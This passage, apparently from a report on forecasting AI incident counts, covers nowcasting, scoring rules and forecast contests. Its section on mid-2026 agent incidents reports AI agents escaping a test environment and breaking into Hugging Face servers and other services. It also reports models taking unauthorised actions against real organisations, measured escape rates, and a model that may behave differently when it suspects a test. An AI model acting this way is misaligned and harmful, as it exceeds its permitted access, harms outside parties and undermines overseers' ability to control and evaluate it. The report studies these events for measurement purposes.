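The forecast for 2025 was also easier than a true one-year forecast because it appeared in November. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the ten months to October had already passed the 2024 total of 233. That rate implies at least 280 incidents for the full year, so at least a third of the year's growth was visible by then.

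The count for 2025 has also kept changing. TechRound reported 346, from a review of the database by the news site Cybernews. After the AI Index reported 362, Atherton listed 41 more events dated 2025 among the entries for May to July 2026, bringing the total to at least 403. Another 33 entered the database between February and April. If the AI Index took its data before any of those arrived, the total is about 436. The forecast of 302 was 13% below the count of 346 and 31% below the count of 436. The team did not say which version of the count they were forecasting.

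The forecast was less accurate about the mix of incidents. It predicted that malicious use would fall from 83 incidents in 2024 to 76 in 2025, while misinformation would rise from 40 to 64 and discrimination and toxic content from 26 to 37. Reports of misinformation and discrimination actually fell, and fraud and scams took a growing share of a larger total. The model blended each category's share with its historical average and with an equal split, which lowered the forecast for the largest category while that category was growing.

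### Counting 2026 before the year is complete

By the end of July 2026, the database held 166 incidents dated 2026, counted from Atherton's three quarterly lists, the first of which ends in January. Scaling that count from seven months to twelve gives 285 for the year, but this is too low because many incidents are added months after they happen. The table shows how the count for each month grew.

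| Month of incident | Recorded by end of January | By end of April | By end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 13 | 30 | 37 |
| February | | 24 | 29 |
| March | | 15 | 24 |
| April | | 6 | 20 |
| May | | | 28 |
| June | | | 13 |
| July | | | 15 |

The January count nearly tripled in six months. A reader who doesn't allow for this increase could conclude from the last column that incidents fell by more than half between January and July.

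A nowcast scales up the incident counts for recent months by the growth already seen in the counts for older months. The count for February to April grew from 45 to 73 over the following quarter, a factor of 1.62. The count for January grew from 30 to 37 in the second quarter after the month ended, a factor of 1.23. Applying these factors to the later months raises the total for January to July from 166 to about 239. At that pace, the full year would have about 410 incidents.

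This estimate could easily be wrong by 50 or more, because each factor comes from a single comparison. It also depends on where editors look for incidents. Eight of May's 28 incidents concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched the local press. Editors have added entries faster since then. Entry numbers on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page reached at least 1836 by late November, 218 more than at the end of July. That is about 55 new entries a month, compared with 36 a month from November to April.

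The ranking of the forecasts for 2026 could depend on when the incidents are counted. If the count is 410, the damped trend's forecast of 427 will be the closest, followed by the regression's 438. The no-change forecast, which repeats the 2025 count of 362, would be 48 too low, and constant percentage growth (562) would be about 150 too high. But the AI Index's first count for 2026 will probably be less complete. If it falls short of 410 by the same proportion as 362 falls short of 403, it will be about 370, and the no-change forecast will be the closest.

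### The agent incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, and were trying to complete a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' summary of OpenAI's technical report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. OpenAI found that its training may have reinforced such behaviour by rewarding agents that worked around obstacles.

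Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic reported the three incidents from its run review, and Meta reported one of its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions that models took against real people and organisations during its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off some safeguards and not told them to stay offline.

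This change barely affects annual totals. Atherton's groups for AI agents and cybersecurity had 12 new entries from February to April and 11 from May to July. Several of the disclosures came too late for the second list, but even twenty more entries would be only about 5% of a year's total. The regression predicted 59 incidents of AI system failure for 2026, and a forecaster could get that number right without expecting an AI model to break into another company.

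Closer monitoring would have given more warning. An OpenAI team had seen agents going online without permission about six weeks before the breach. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue. The database dates the breach to 11 July. Similar signals seem very often not to have been followed by a breach, so these were probably less useful as forecasts than they look in hindsight.

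Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Anonymous sources described these as steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. They include failed and successful attempts, from both internal testing and real-world use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm. If a few dozen seriously affected an outside organisation, well under 1% of these warning signs would have been followed by such an event.

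Part of the surge also came from people searching more thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure. The database dates one incident from that review to 30 July, the day Anthropic announced its findings, although the test took place earlier. In a trend fitted to those dates, an increase in reviews would look like an increase in break-ins.

### One set of events, very different counts

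The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers all 19 actions from the UK tests in one entry. Axios reports that the researchers traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, which is a reason to group them. The Hugging Face breach also has one entry, but it would be at least three incidents if counted by organisation and at least 41 if counted by server. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that it counts as none under California's law, because officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

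The tens of thousands of cases under investigation are more than ten times the total number of entries in the AI Incident Database. Editors would reject most of them as ordinary test failures. But the database accepts near misses in which something outside the system prevented the harm, and a test environment that blocks an escape arguably meets that criterion. If editors accepted 1% of 20,000 cases, the 200 new entries would raise the 2025 count by the same percentage as it had grown from 2024.

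Low rates can also produce large counts, because the companies run so many tests. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test. Half a million such runs would produce 7,500 attempts. But Anthropic designed that test so the model could finish the task only by escaping, which makes the rate weak evidence about ordinary use.

Even the companies' own counts have gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs. If the missing logs were like the others, which they may not be, a full count would be about 11% higher. The choice of definition changes the count much more.

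A draft industry scheme would add another definition. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would report cases where an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. A forecast of "agent incidents" for 2027 could refer to any of these counts if it doesn't define the term.

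### Rates can fall faster than a trend can follow

Test results suggest that the rate of such behaviour can change greatly between model versions. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

If the rate of incidents outside the laboratory fell in the same proportion, use would have to grow more than twelvefold to keep the number of incidents level. A trend fitted to the middle of 2026 would then predict far too many. But the rate may not fall as much outside the test as in it. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rate also varies with the test. Opus 5.5 has a rate of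 3.3% here and 1.5% in the test that Mills describes, which measures different actions.

These test rates are more useful to a forecaster than the number of disclosures because they have a known denominator and compare models under the same conditions. Developers can also measure them before release, which gives advance notice. Nobody has yet published matching rates from ordinary use, so we don't know how well the test rates predict them.

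### Scoring rival methods fairly

A fair comparison of forecasting methods uses old versions of the record, so that no method benefits from later revisions. The AI Incident Database has kept weekly snapshots since March 2021. In a rolling forecast, a researcher could give every method only the snapshot from the end of one quarter, ask for a forecast of the next, and then repeat the process one quarter later. For each quarter, all the methods need the same target, such as "incidents dated April to June, as recorded on 31 December".

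The methods should give probabilities as well as a best guess. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The simplest is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The table shows scores for forecasts of 2025 that someone could have made from annual counts, using 362 as the outcome. The "clustered" forecasts use the negative binomial distribution with *r* = 10 from earlier sections.

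| Forecast for 2025 | Centre | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No change, Poisson | 233 | −34.4 |
| No change, clustered | 233 | −6.8 |
| Growth from mixed vintages, Poisson | 364 | −3.9 |
| Growth from mixed vintages, clustered | 364 | −5.7 |
| Growth from first-published counts, Poisson | 441 | −11.4 |
| Growth from first-published counts, clustered | 441 | −5.9 |

The forecast with the best score was narrow and happened to be centred in the right place. The same approach does much worse with consistent vintages. The clustered forecasts are safer, and their scores differ little. The growth forecast scored 1.1 better than the no-change forecast, which means it gave the outcome about three times as much probability. This is some evidence for the trend, but it is not decisive.

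It would take several years of annual totals to tell clearly which forecast is better. If counts grow by 55% a year with this much clustering, each new year multiplies the odds in favour of the growth forecast by about 3 on average, so three years would bring them to roughly 27 to 1. If the true growth is 10%, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 65 years. Quarterly counts and separate categories provide more scores, although one election or one popular new tool can affect many of them at once.

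Another common choice is the continuous ranked probability score. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the count is at most *x*, and *y* is the actual count, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For a forecast that names a single number, the score is just the absolute error, so it can compare point forecasts with full distributions. It is also much less sensitive than the log score to an outcome that a forecaster thought almost impossible. That may be a drawback when the rare outcomes matter most.

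Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome, and for 90% intervals it should be about 90%. With 20 independent forecasts, a well-calibrated method would have 15 or fewer intervals that contain the outcome about 4% of the time. But a forecaster can improve coverage by making the intervals wider. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If there are 1,000 incidents in 2030, the regression's interval of 1,250 to 2,500 will score 1,250 + 20 × 250, or 6,250, while a more cautious interval of 400 to 3,000 would score 2,600. If there are 2,000 incidents, the regression's interval will score 1,250 and the cautious one would still score 2,600.

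### Lessons from forecasting contests

Contests on wars and epidemics have used these methods with far more data than AI forecasters have. In the Oslo conflict contest, decision trees ranked first among the contributed models for small areas, but in two of six earlier test years they had barely beaten the best simple benchmark. Someone who had tested them only in those two years could reasonably have concluded that their hundred or so predictors added nothing. The hackathon forecast's three test years are no more reliable a guide than those two.

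Epidemics are a closer parallel in one respect, because case counts can grow exponentially and then suddenly stop growing. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models' forecasts of deaths in the first year and a half of the pandemic. A third of the models did no better than a baseline that assumes no change from the latest week. The most consistently accurate forecast was one that combined the others. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead, which is a reason for caution about five-year forecasts of AI incidents.

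Combining helps because errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of *V*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

V(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 13% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, but by under 3% if it is 0.9. Two trends fitted to the same incident database will have highly correlated errors, so averaging them helps little. Combining a trend with an estimate based on test results should help more, if both are reasonably accurate. With only a few past scores, equal weights are usually safer than weights based on past performance, because one lucky year could give a poor method most of the weight.

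### Results that would favour each view

The strongest evidence for forecasting from the recent base rate would be a first-published 2026 count near 362, followed by good scores for no-change forecasts in most categories. One such year would not be enough, because a real trend can pause. A count above 490 would favour projecting growth in full, and a count between about 400 and 460 would favour damping it.

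Researchers should test whether exposure models forecast incidents better by accounting for how much people use a system. They should score each model twice, once with predicted mileage or user numbers and once with the actual figures. If a model does well only with the actual figures, its account of the hazard may be right, but forecasters still need a better way to predict use. Robotaxis are a good place to start because Waymo publishes its mileage.

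The methods borrowed from climate science need tests other than annual totals. Researchers should use a model of extremes to forecast how many losses will exceed fixed amounts, such as $1 million and $10 million. The model gains support if the larger losses occur about as often as predicted. Attribution produces ratios, so new trials and staggered releases are its best tests. Before each trial, researchers could forecast the ratio between groups with and without AI, as forecasters did for the laboratory study.

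The next few model releases offer the clearest test of estimates built from mechanisms. A developer could publish a model's escape rate in a fixed set of tests, forecast the rate of unauthorised actions per million ordinary tasks, and then have outside reviewers count those actions after release. If the rate in ordinary use falls roughly twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, as the rate in Anthropic's test did, such tests would deserve much more weight than past counts. If it barely changes, the newer model may behave better only when a task looks like a test.
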